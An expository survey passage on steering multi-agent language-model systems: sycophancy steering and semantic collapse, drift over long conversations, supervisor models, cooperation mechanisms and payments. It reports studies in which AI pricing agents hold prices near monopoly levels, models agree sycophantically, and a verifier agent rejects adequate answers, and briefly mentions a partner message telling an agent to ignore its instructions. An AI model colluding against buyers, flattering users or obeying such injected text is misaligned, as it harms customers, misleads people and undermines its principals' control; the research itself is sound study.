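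That division won't suit every task. Suppose the programmer gets stuck and returns the same broken file three times. A reviewer that fixes the file oversteps its role, but it may be the only agent that can rescue the project. A team that coordinates well would let the reviewer fix it, while a reviewer steered firmly towards its role might send a fourth round of comments. Yang and colleagues did not test cases like this, where keeping to a role conflicts with good teamwork.

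## Reducing sycophancy in groups of conversing models

Unlike ChatDev's agents, which had a program to finish and assigned roles, models that simply talk to each other have no task or roles, and their conversations tend to stay within a narrow range. Agreeableness helped Ong and colleagues' agents cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, but in an open discussion it could lead every agent to agree with the last speaker. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering agents against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever they are talking to, keeps a conversation more varied.

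### Semantic collapse

Kong and colleagues use the term "semantic collapse" when a conversation covers a narrower and narrower range of ideas and separate conversations don't end up far apart in meaning. This can happen even if the agents keep using new words.

In the basic set-up, three copies of one model talk without a topic, task or reward. They speak in random order each round. A separate model selects which messages to pass on to the other copies, which each reply once. Each copy's prompt contains the recent rounds and some older messages retrieved from a database, but nothing from outside the conversation. The longest conversations lasted 1,000 rounds, with three runs for each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Most tests of possible remedies lasted 200 rounds, also with three runs per condition.

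To measure diversity, Kong and colleagues divide each conversation into blocks of ten rounds and use an embedding model to convert each block's text into a vector e. Within-run diversity at block t is

1 − cos(eₜ, e₁),

the distance between the current block and the first one. Cross-run diversity is one minus the average cosine similarity between blocks at the same point in different runs. Both measures are zero when the vectors point the same way.

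In the second half of the long conversations, within-run diversity averaged only 0.192, although the agents' vocabulary kept growing. Kong and colleagues also compared shorter model conversations with Reddit threads on the same topics. The threads moved further from their starting points, by an average of 0.140.

A conversation that stays a steady distance from its starting point isn't necessarily narrowing, because it could keep reaching new subjects that are all equally far from the first. Kong and colleagues therefore also calculate the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct meanings in a stretch of text divided by the number of pieces compared. This score fell by 0.020 between the early and late parts of the long conversations (95% confidence interval 0.003 to 0.038). In the comparison with Reddit, people scored 0.313 higher than the models. The models seem to start out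 narrow and then narrow a little further, so "collapse" may be too strong a word.

### A vector against agreement

Kong and colleagues steered Llama 3 8B, a much older and smaller model than the newest ones in their study. They built the steering vector from a public set of survey questions, each with one answer that matches the user's stated view and one that does not. They averaged the activations over the tokens of each answer, took the mean difference between the two kinds of answer, and scaled the result to length one. Subtracting this vector should make the model less likely to agree.

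They used 2,000 questions to build the vectors and another 300 to choose the layer and strength. The score on these 300 is the average difference in log probability between the matching and non-matching answers. Layer 20 gave the best control in both directions. The score at that layer was 1.529 without steering, 0.632 at a strength of −10 and 0.244 at −20. The matching answer was therefore about 4.6 times as likely as the other without steering, 1.9 times at −10 and 1.3 times at −20.

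Kong and colleagues chose a steering strength of −10 because stronger steering reduced sycophancy further but disrupted the model's open-ended writing. This setting removed about 59% of the measured bias, but the model still favoured the user's view.

Even at −10, the model overcorrected. When a user asked for support in an argument with a friend, the steered model sensibly declined to take sides without hearing from the friend. But when asked whether it agreed that 2 + 2 = 4, it began with "No" and then wrote that the statement was a fact, not open to disagreement. Kong and colleagues call this "forced contrarianism". The vectors in *SteerCheck* also made a model worse at agreeing with users who were right.

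### The steered group

Kong and colleagues then put three steered agents into the usual conversation and compared them with unsteered Llama agents over 200 rounds. The table shows how steering and some of the other interventions changed diversity, each relative to its own baseline.

| Intervention | Model | Within-run diversity | Cross-run diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering against sycophancy | Llama 3 8B | +0.022 | +0.010 |
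| Penalising text that resembles recent messages | Llama 3 8B | −0.034 | −0.106 |
| Mixing different models in one group | Three models | −0.011 | −0.086 |
| Asking for diverse contributions | Average of four models | +0.054 | −0.035 |
| Reinforcement learning for diversity | Qwen 7B | +0.403 | +0.259 |

Neither effect of steering was distinguishable from zero (p = 0.41 within runs and 0.82 across runs), but an experiment with only three runs per condition could easily miss a real effect. Unsteered Llama groups in the test of the penalty averaged 0.144 within runs and 0.214 across runs. Given the published standard errors, the steering results are compatible with an increase of more than half in either measure, and also with a decrease. Steering probably didn't change the conversation dramatically, but the experiment can't rule out a moderate improvement.

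Reinforcement learning had by far the largest effect, but it made the agents write nonsense. Each run repeated different nonsense, which increased the distance between runs. The within-run figure is also misleading, because it falls to +0.094, well within chance, when measured from rounds 11 to 20 instead of the first ten. Raising the temperature to 2 instead reduced cross-run diversity from 0.45 to 0.02 in groups running on the open model Phi-4, while their vocabulary grew about 36-fold. These measures are therefore hard to interpret unless the agents' text makes sense.

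### Is sycophancy the cause?

Kong and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is not the sole or dominant cause of collapse. The steering experiment supports this only weakly, since it left about two-fifths of the bias in place and had few runs. Their better evidence comes from conversations with only one agent, where a model continued from its own earlier text and had nobody to agree with. It also moved away from its starting point at first and then levelled off. Explaining this as the model agreeing with itself would stretch the idea of sycophancy a long way.

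Kong and colleagues suggest that the cause is how models reuse text already in the context. Some attention heads, called induction heads, match the current text to an earlier occurrence and make whatever followed it more likely to come next. Kong and colleagues replayed conversations through Llama 3 8B and examined 759 places where such a repetition could occur. In 61% of them, the model's top prediction was the continuation that had been most common earlier. This shows that the mechanism operates in these conversations, but they did not switch off the heads to see whether the conversations became more varied.

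*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) instead attributes the loss of diversity in idea-generating groups to which agents interact with each other. This interaction pattern may worsen the loss in a group, but it can't explain why a single model's text also levels off.

### Why the benchmark result may not carry over

The survey questions measure whether a model gives in to a user's stated opinion, but the group has no user and often no opinion to accept or reject. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (2025) argues that sycophancy between agents needs its own definition and measures, and finds that it can end debates before the agents reach the right answer. Kong and colleagues could have checked whether steering made their agents agree with each other less. A first step would have been to compare the referee model's labels for each message (positive, negative or neutral) with and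 without steering.

Agents that disagree more do not necessarily discuss more topics. If one agent praises teamwork and another denies that it is useful, both are discussing teamwork, and the embeddings of their messages will probably be close. A vector that reverses "yes" and "no" could therefore work perfectly without changing the topic.

Repeated interaction can also cancel out a large change in each agent. Suppose the agents start with different views and close half of the gap between them in every round. After ten rounds, 0.1% of the gap is left. If steering cuts their tendency to agree by 59%, they close about 20% of the gap each round, and 10% is left after ten rounds. But after fifty rounds only about 0.001% is left, so steering has only delayed agreement. A lasting difference would require something that keeps pushing the agents apart. Kong and colleagues tried inserting unrelated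 passages every 30 rounds, but these diverted the conversation only temporarily.

Debates over questions with correct answers provide a more practical test, because agreement can make the answers measurably worse. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) used a prompt meant to make agents value correctness over agreement, but the agents changed correct answers to incorrect ones no less often than without it. Either the prompt failed to reduce sycophancy or the agents changed their answers for other reasons, such as finding a wrong argument convincing.

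### How steering builds up over a conversation

Kong and colleagues chose their steering strength based on replies to single prompts, then used it for 200 rounds. Its effect may change over a conversation that long.

One reason is how models process earlier text. At each layer, a language model stores a key and a value for every token it has processed. When it processes a new token, it compares that token's query with the stored keys to weight the earlier tokens, then combines their values using those weights. Steering a token changes the keys and values stored for it in later layers. The model uses these when it processes later tokens, which also receive the steering vector directly.

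This can add up over a long text. Suppose the vector gives each token a push of 1, and each token also picks up half of the average push on the tokens before it. The first token gets a push of 1, the second gets 1.5, and the push on later tokens approaches 2. An experimenter who tested only short replies would underestimate the push in long ones.

The effects of steering also persist through the text a model writes. A model whose context contains twenty of its own contrarian replies is likely to write another, even after the experimenter stops steering. Agents exchange text, not stored keys and values, so steering one agent can affect another only through text. An unsteered agent could pick up a steered agent's habits by reading its replies.

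*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (Belitsky, Kopiczko et al., 2025) describes how edits can compound across layers and tokens into "oversteering". To avoid this, its method edits the stored keys and values once, after the model has read the prompt, and changes nothing while the model writes. In tests on reasoning questions with six small models and four benchmarks, this method scored higher than ordinary activation steering in 19 of the 24 combinations, mostly by small margins. The tests did not involve conversations, so they don't show whether the single edit prevents build-up over many turns.

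### What happens over twenty turns

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, tested steering in 20-turn conversations. They steered Qwen3-8B towards one of five concepts and asked a fixed series of follow-up questions. A reply counted as a success if a judge model gave it at least 1 out of 2 both for expressing the concept and for fluency. They tuned the strength of each method on the first turn.

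| Method | Successful replies, first turn | Successful replies, last turn |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 36% | 10% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Xenos and colleagues' method | 93% | 80% |

The plain mean-difference vector failed because the model got stuck repeating itself. Linear-AcT, which rescales and shifts activations instead of adding a fixed vector, stayed effective for longer. When given the instruction, the model wrote fluently but gradually stopped following it.

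Xenos and colleagues' own method tries to remove everything from the vector except the concept. It starts with the difference between the average activation for the target concept and the average across all concepts. It then keeps only the part along directions in which examples of the target vary a lot and examples of the other concepts vary little. In a separate test, they drew most of the examples from one topic, so that a simple vector would pick up the topic along with the concept. This lowered the method's score by 46% without the filtering step and by 12% with it.

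Filtering probably helps in long conversations because any unintended content in a vector also builds up. But even with this method, the share of successful replies fell by 13 points between the first turn and the last because the model wrote worse, although the concept appeared in 95% of replies on the first turn and 98% on the last. The experiment can't separate the effect of stored keys and values from the effect of the text, because both remained in place throughout. The follow-up questions were also fixed, whereas another agent's replies would depend on what the model wrote.

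Steering can also fade over a conversation. *DIAL* (2026) tested a steering method, trained only on single replies, on ten requests in a row. From the second turn onwards, its scores averaged 0.65 points lower than when the same requests were asked separately. When half of the training requests came after one to four unrelated turns, the score stayed between 1.33 and 1.49 throughout, while the original version had fallen to 0.75 by the tenth turn. Experimenters therefore can't assume that steering will get stronger over time, and need to measure it at the length of conversation their agents will have.

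### Steering for less of the time

If repeated steering causes the damage, steering only briefly may be enough. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, apply the vector for a short span starting at the last token of the prompt, and sometimes only at that token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the effect of continuous steering and did less harm to the model's general abilities. It could even control the format of a final answer that came after reasoning.

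Zhu and Zhu also prove that, under certain conditions, changing the activation of one existing token has the same effect on an attention head as adding a token to the prompt. The proof assumes that the rest of the context stays fixed and covers a single layer, so it doesn't show that steering and prompting are equivalent in a whole model. But it helps explain how a brief edit can have a lasting effect, since later tokens can keep attending to the edited token much as they would to an instruction.

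Other methods try to make steering less harmful or apply it only when needed. *Don't Lose Focus*, by Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, argues that steering draws attention away from important tokens, and restricts the steering so that the model keeps attending to those tokens. In a group conversation, this might help an agent keep track of who said what. A probe could also set the steering strength, as it did for the software-writing agents, so that steering applies only when an agent starts to give in.

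An agent may also need correction even if nobody has steered it. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes earlier work in which Llama 2 70B drifted from its assigned personality within eight rounds of talking with itself. It also cites evidence that telling agents to debate makes their personalities less stable, so trying to prevent agreement by instruction may have the same effect.

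*The Assistant Axis* (2026) counters this kind of drift with activation capping, which limits how far activations can move along one direction. Unlike constant steering, a cap changes nothing while the activations stay within the limit. In case studies of conversations that had gone wrong, capping kept the model closer to its usual character and reduced harmful replies. The case studies replayed the same user messages each time, but in a live group, changing one agent's replies would also change what the others say next.

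## Steering compared with instructions, training and changed rules

Most steering experiments compare steered agents with unsteered ones. But someone who wants agents to work together can also tell them how to behave, train them, have another model supervise them, or change the rules so that cooperating is in their interest.

### Copying a prompt's effect into the activations

Activation steering has usually worked less well than a well-written prompt. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) examine what a prompt does that a steering vector doesn't. They take a reply that a model wrote under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic, and run the same words through the model with and without the instruction. The difference between the two activations at each token is the instruction's effect on that token. This effect is strong at some tokens and almost absent at others,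 whereas an ordinary steering vector is applied with equal strength at every token.

Their replacement for the prompt is the edit

h′ = h + αλ(h)z, with λ(h) = max(0, w·h + b).

Here z is a direction and λ(h) is a strength calculated from the current activation h. For example, if w = (1, 0) and b = −1, then λ is 0 at h = (1, 2), so the edit changes nothing, while at h = (3, 2) λ is 2 and the edit adds 2αz. In the main version, training adjusts z, w and b to bring the edited activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. Training uses only replies in which the instruction worked, so the edit can in principle do better than the prompt it copies.

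Heyman and Vandeputte tested the method on three traits (evil, sycophancy and a tendency to hallucinate). The table gives the average trait score out of 100 when each method's strength is set so that its replies are as coherent as those produced by prompting.

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained edit varying by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
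| Trained constant edit, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained edit varying by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

The plain mean difference, which Sun and Zhang used in their economic games, scored a third to a half as much as the instruction. Varying the strength by token helped a lot at a single layer but made little difference across all layers, so most of the improvement seems to come from training the edit and applying it at every layer.

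On 500 concepts in each of two Gemma models, the best edit scored 0.87 and 1.12 out of 2, compared with 0.73 and 1.08 for prompting and 0.64 and 0.60 for LoRA fine-tuning. However, it made the smaller model's answers noticeably less relevant. It also didn't consistently beat prompting on formatting instructions, and a single direction could not reproduce some of them. Combining the instruction with a one-layer edit worked better, raising the share of formatting instructions followed from 62–86% to 83–93%, usually with some loss of coherence.

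None of these tests involved a partner. In a game, an edit trained to copy a prompt would probably copy the prompt's faults too. For example, Qwen3 cooperated less when Han and colleagues told it that it was cooperative. But a prompt can also contain a condition, such as "cooperate only with partners that cooperated last time". Because λ depends on the activation, an edit trained on that prompt could in principle switch on and off with that condition. Steering may also have an advantage when a hostile partner sends a message telling the agent to ignore its instructions. The message can't remove the steering vector, although it can change the activations that the vector is added to.

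### A supervisor that steers in words

Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) use "steer" in a different sense in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*. They train a language model to watch other agents at work and write to them when they go off course, without editing any activations.

They target goal drift, in which an agent pursues a temporary subgoal at the expense of the whole task. In one example, a team's verifier keeps rejecting answers that are already good enough, and the searchers have to start again. This is almost the reverse of the overstepping that DRAS corrects. The verifier is following its role too zealously, so a role vector might make the problem worse.

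Whenever the supervisor has something new to read, it first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment about whether to step in. The relative probability of "yes" sets the chance that it moves to a slower stage, in which it reasons about the situation and writes an intervention. To train the supervisor, Shen and colleagues restart tasks from intermediate points, with and without an intervention, and reward the interventions that improve the final result. The supervised agents' weights don't change.

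On questions that required searching Wikipedia, a Qwen2.5-7B agent working alone had an F1 score of 42.7, which measures overlap with the correct answer. Having a trained Qwen3-8B model plan the search beforehand raised the score to 45.9, and having the same kind of model check the answer afterwards raised it to 44.9. The supervisor, which intervened during the task, raised it to 49.4 with fewer than one intervention per task. A plan can't anticipate everything the search will find, and a final check comes too late to prevent wasted effort.

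Supervising a team of five agents with different roles was harder. The supervisor could attach a note to a message passing between agents or send the message back. An untrained supervisor that had to intervene at every handoff lowered the team's score from 42.5 to 35.3 and raised the number of turns per task from 9.2 to 24.1. After training, a supervisor free to act at every handoff raised the score to 47.8, with 11.9 turns per task.

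The improvement came entirely from questions that require combining several facts, where the average benchmark score rose from 35.8 to 46.3. On single-fact questions, the average fell from 51.5 to 49.8. This fits the idea that supervision helps when agents depend on each other's work. However, the supervisor in the first test was a newer and stronger model than the search agent, so some of the gains may come from its better reasoning rather than from keeping agents on task.

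In the single-agent setting, the same supervisor also raised scores by 6 to 16 points for three models it had not trained with. A steering vector doesn't transfer so easily, because each model has its own activations. Supervision in words could also work with closed models, but running another model to read the agents' work costs money.

### Rules that make cooperation pay

A platform where agents from different companies meet can control the rules even if it has no control over the agents. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared four kinds of rule change, which it calls cooperation mechanisms. It tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, and every prompt told the model to maximise its own points.

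The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game in which both players move at once, and the traveller's dilemma. In the traveller's dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. If the prices match, both receive that amount. Otherwise both receive the lower price, plus $2 for the player who named it and minus $2 for the other. Each player therefore has a reason to slightly undercut the other, until both name $2.

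With the rules unchanged, the newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned first. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the games and about 20% of the time in the public goods game. It earned less on average than it would have if everyone had defected. Earlier studies reported more cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and the instruction to maximise points probably explains part of the difference.

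The four mechanisms are easiest to explain with CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, in which T, R, P and S are 3, 2, 1 and 0.

- **Repetition** has the same players meet again with probability 0.8 after each round, and they can see the last three rounds. By the earlier formula, the threat of permanent retaliation is enough to sustain cooperation when this probability is at least (3 − 2)/(3 − 1), or one half.
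- **Reputation** gives each player a new partner every round and shows the partner's recent record. A fuller version also shows the records of the partner's past partners, which can help distinguish an unprovoked defection from a punishment.
- **Mediation** lets players hand their decision to a mediator whose plan is public. For example, the mediator might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. Delegating then never earns less than defecting, and earns 2 instead of 1 if the partner also delegates.
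- **Contracts** attach payments to moves. If a lone defector has to pay its partner 2 points, the defector ends up with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Cooperating now earns 2 whatever the partner does, and defecting earns 1.

For mediation and contracts, the models proposed terms, voted on them and played under the winning proposal. The table shows the average payoff, on a scale where 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which models that earned more became more common. Tewolde and colleagues could not run this simulation for reputation.

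| Mechanism | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.227 | – |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.321 | – |
| Repetition | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| Mediation | 0.695 | 1.000 |
| Contracts | 0.801 | 0.999 |

In theory, all four mechanisms can support full cooperation between selfish players, so the differences reflect how well the models used them. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that contracts work well because they state the new incentives explicitly, while a player has to interpret a reputation. The models interpreted reputations oddly, cooperating less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record. Tewolde also cautions that the study tested only one or two versions of each mechanism, so other designs could change the ranking.

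Even when a mechanism greatly improves the total payoff, the average can also hide a low payoff for the most generous player. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have if everyone had cooperated, while Claude earned only 0.56. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" in this setting.

The selection results suggest that a single agent steered towards cooperation would probably die out if people chose agents by how much they earned. Without a mechanism, GPT-4o disappeared from the simulated population because it was willing to cooperate. When there was a mechanism, selection favoured cooperation because the models that used the mechanism badly became rarer, not because any model learned.

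Mechanisms don't remove the need for coordination. Everyone defecting is still an equilibrium, meaning no player can do better by changing its own behaviour alone, so the players have to arrive at the better equilibrium together. When Tewolde and colleagues added a stag hunt as a check, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 often failed to settle on hunting stag. Every mechanism except contracts solved this problem for GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, possibly because contracts were too complicated for these models.

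### When the right amount of cooperation depends on the risk

In those dilemmas, everyone cooperating is better than everyone defecting. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which cooperation is sometimes a waste. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, a player can put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common fund. If the fund holds less than 120 units at the end, a disaster destroys everyone's remaining units with probability p.

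If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units and keeps 20. If nobody contributes and the risk is p, each player keeps an average of 40(1 − p), which is 36 at a risk of 10% and 4 at 90%. The group should therefore meet the target when the risk is above one half and contribute nothing when it is below.

Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five companies: Grok 4.20, Qwen3-235B, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. All except Grok contributed about 20 units at every positive level of risk, and Grok contributed much more. Strong risk aversion could explain why the models contributed at a risk of 10%. But all except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing helped nobody.

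Instructions fixed only part of this. When the prompt stated that only the player's own final cash mattered, Claude's contribution at zero risk fell from 18 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4. At a risk of 10%, both still contributed about 20 units. Only GPT-5.6 Luna gave much less at low risk than at high risk (7.7 units against 20.1). Yet all three models mostly gave the right answer when asked separately which strategy would earn more.

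A small shortfall from one agent can cause a mixed group to fail. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, with each agent contributing exactly 20 units. Qwen usually contributes 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, for a total of 18. With these contributions, five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent would put in 118 units, just short of the target. Such groups succeeded in only 11 of 30 games.

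A generous member can cover a gap like this. Adding one Grok agent to five Qwen agents was enough for the group to succeed in most games, although the other models always earned more than Grok when they played alongside it. Groups made up entirely of generous Grok agents always reached the target, but each member kept an average of only 5 units, when the best possible average across all risk levels was 25.5. A generosity vector might produce groups like these, whereas the Gemini agents only needed one of them to anticipate the shortfall and contribute 2 more.

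### Paying agents until they coordinate

Game theorists also use "steering" to mean adding rewards to a game while the agents are learning to play it. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents Under Model Uncertainty* (Huang, Thoma and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a stag hunt. Two players earn 5 each if both hunt and 2 each if both gather. If only one hunts, the hunter earns 0 and the gatherer earns 4.

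If the partner hunts with probability q, hunting earns 5q on average and gathering earns 2 + 2q, so hunting earns more only when q is above two-thirds. Learners that both start below that level drift towards gathering. If an outside mediator pays a player s for hunting, the threshold falls to (2 − s)/3, which is one-third when s is 1. Once both players hunt more than two-thirds of the time, the mediator can stop paying because hunting then earns more without the payment.

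In general, the agents update their policies according to

πₜ₊₁ ~ f(πₜ, r + uₜ),

where r is the game's own reward, uₜ is the added reward and f is the agents' learning rule. The mediator tries to minimise both the distance between the final policies and the desired ones and the total it has to pay.

The mediator may not know how quickly the agents learn. In one experiment, payments designed for fast learners brought slow learners close enough to the target in 13% of runs. A strategy that updated its estimate of the learning speed succeeded in 87% of runs with slow learners and 99% with fast ones. In another experiment, the mediator saw only the agents' recent moves and still got two neural networks in a grid world to hunt stag instead of hares. The agents in both experiments were small networks or simple learning rules, so the results may not carry over to language models.

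Payments also have theoretical limits. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) shows that in games with several steps, a mediator can't always guide the agents to the best equilibrium if it sees only the moves they actually make and has a fixed budget per round. Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, let the mediator make recommendations and learn what the agents want. They prove that average payments can then shrink roughly in proportion to T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds. This is slow, since halving the bound takes about 256 times as many rounds.

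In *Learning to Mediate Equilibrium Selection in LLM Games*, Liu, Riemer and colleagues trained a mediator for language models using only the group's welfare as feedback, without access to the models' internals. The mediator learned to intervene only in games where the models coordinated badly on their own. It did better than always or never intervening, and about as well as mid-ranking mediators designed by hand, but it generalised poorly when the prompts changed.

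A fixed vector lacks this selectiveness, but it could be applied temporarily, as payments can. If a vector made two learning agents hunt stag more than two-thirds of the time, an experimenter could remove it and the agents might keep hunting stag. Language models with frozen weights would have to learn to do this from the history in their prompts, and it isn't clear that they would.

### When sellers cooperate

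Two sellers can cooperate by both keeping their prices high. For them, this is a prisoner's dilemma in which undercutting the other seller is defection, and customers benefit when a seller defects.

Suppose buyers want 10 − p units at price p, and each unit costs 2 to make. If competition drives the price down to cost, the sellers make no profit and the buyers gain 32, the difference between the most they would have paid and what they do pay. If the sellers hold the price at 6, they earn a total of 16, but the buyers' gain falls to 8. An experiment that counted only the sellers' payoffs would record an improvement of 16, although the combined gain of buyers and sellers has fallen from 32 to 24.

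In *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026), models from nine families set prices in two-seller markets under two prompts. On the study's index, 0 is the competitive level and about 1 is the monopoly level. In 1,500 rounds under one prompt, GPT-5 had a median of 0.54 and never fell to the competitive level. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median was above 1 under both prompts, and it stayed above the competitive level in more than 98% of rounds. The open models were less consistent, and only Qwen-2.5 14B, under one of the prompts, priced above the competitive level in most rounds.

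CoopEval also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, which nearly always defected in single-round games. Its high prices can therefore be explained without any general kindness towards other sellers, since even selfish sellers have a reason to avoid price wars in a repeated market.

Telling models not to collude works in some studies. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), an instruction to avoid collusion lowered prices to between $1.03 and $1.05, close to the cost of production and below the competitive equilibrium. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), sellers told to maximise profit without colluding made no more than the competitive profit on average.

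Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, got a weaker result with DeepSeek-V3.1, where a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Changing the sellers' payoffs to include expected damages for collusion brought prices close to that level, and adding another active seller lowered them further. These rule changes have the advantage of not depending on whether a model follows a warning.

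Using different models in the same market doesn't reliably reduce collusion. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) finds that mixing models does not in itself reduce it, and that the seller that raises the price may not profit most. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, pairing a large model with a small one could even help the sellers collude, because the small one followed the large one's high price. Prices fell when the sellers differed in other ways.

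The reply to the objection about outsiders is to aim for the welfare of everyone affected instead of cooperation as such. Tewolde makes this point about mechanisms, writing that evaluations need to cover "who benefits and who bears the costs". This aim is difficult to build into a steering vector. An agreeableness vector comes from text about how to treat other people in general, and a pricing agent's closest counterpart is its rival, not the buyers. Steering the agent towards agreeableness might reduce price wars at the buyers' expense. An experimenter can at least check for this by reporting the buyers' gains and losses.

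### Access, defectors, cost and checking

The approaches differ in what they require and in what happens when a partner defects.

| Approach | Access needed | If a partner defects | Main cost | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | The model's activations | A fixed vector keeps pushing towards cooperation | Finding a vector and strength that work | Test behaviour in each new setting |
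| Instructions | The prompt | The prompt can set a condition, but the model may not follow it | A longer prompt | Read the prompt, then test behaviour |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or a provider's training service | Depends on the partners used in training | Training | Test behaviour in each new setting |
| Supervision in words | The agents' messages | The supervisor can intervene if it notices | Running another model | Read the interventions and compare results |
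| Contracts and mediators | Control of the rules | Good terms make defection costly or withdraw cooperation | Agreeing on terms and enforcing them | Calculate the incentives, then test behaviour |
| Added rewards | Control of the payoffs, and agents that learn | The mediator can change the payments | The payments | Compare behaviour during and after payment |

Many users can't choose steering because they use a closed model through its provider's service and can't read or edit its activations. Only the provider and people running open models can use it. Even a company that can steer its own agents usually can't steer the agents they interact with.

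Steering is also hard for others to verify because it requires access to the model. Suppose one company says it has added a cooperation vector to its negotiating agent. A partner can't see the vector and would have to infer its effect from the agent's behaviour. With a public mediator or an enforceable contract, the partner can read the terms and work out what each move will earn before choosing one.

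Steering takes little computation to run once a vector exists, and in the role experiments DRAS took much less computation to prepare than LoRA. An operator can easily adjust the strength of steering or remove it immediately. These advantages matter most when the operator controls the whole team and its members share a goal, as with the drones and the software-writing agents. In an open market, a fixed cooperation vector makes an agent easier to exploit, so changing the rules is safer.

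Steering could also help agents make use of better rules. In CoopEval, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote, even though delegating was usually a sound choice. A steering vector or instruction that made them delegate could raise their own payoffs as well as the group's. If only one agent delegated, a mediator like the one described above would protect it by defecting on its behalf.
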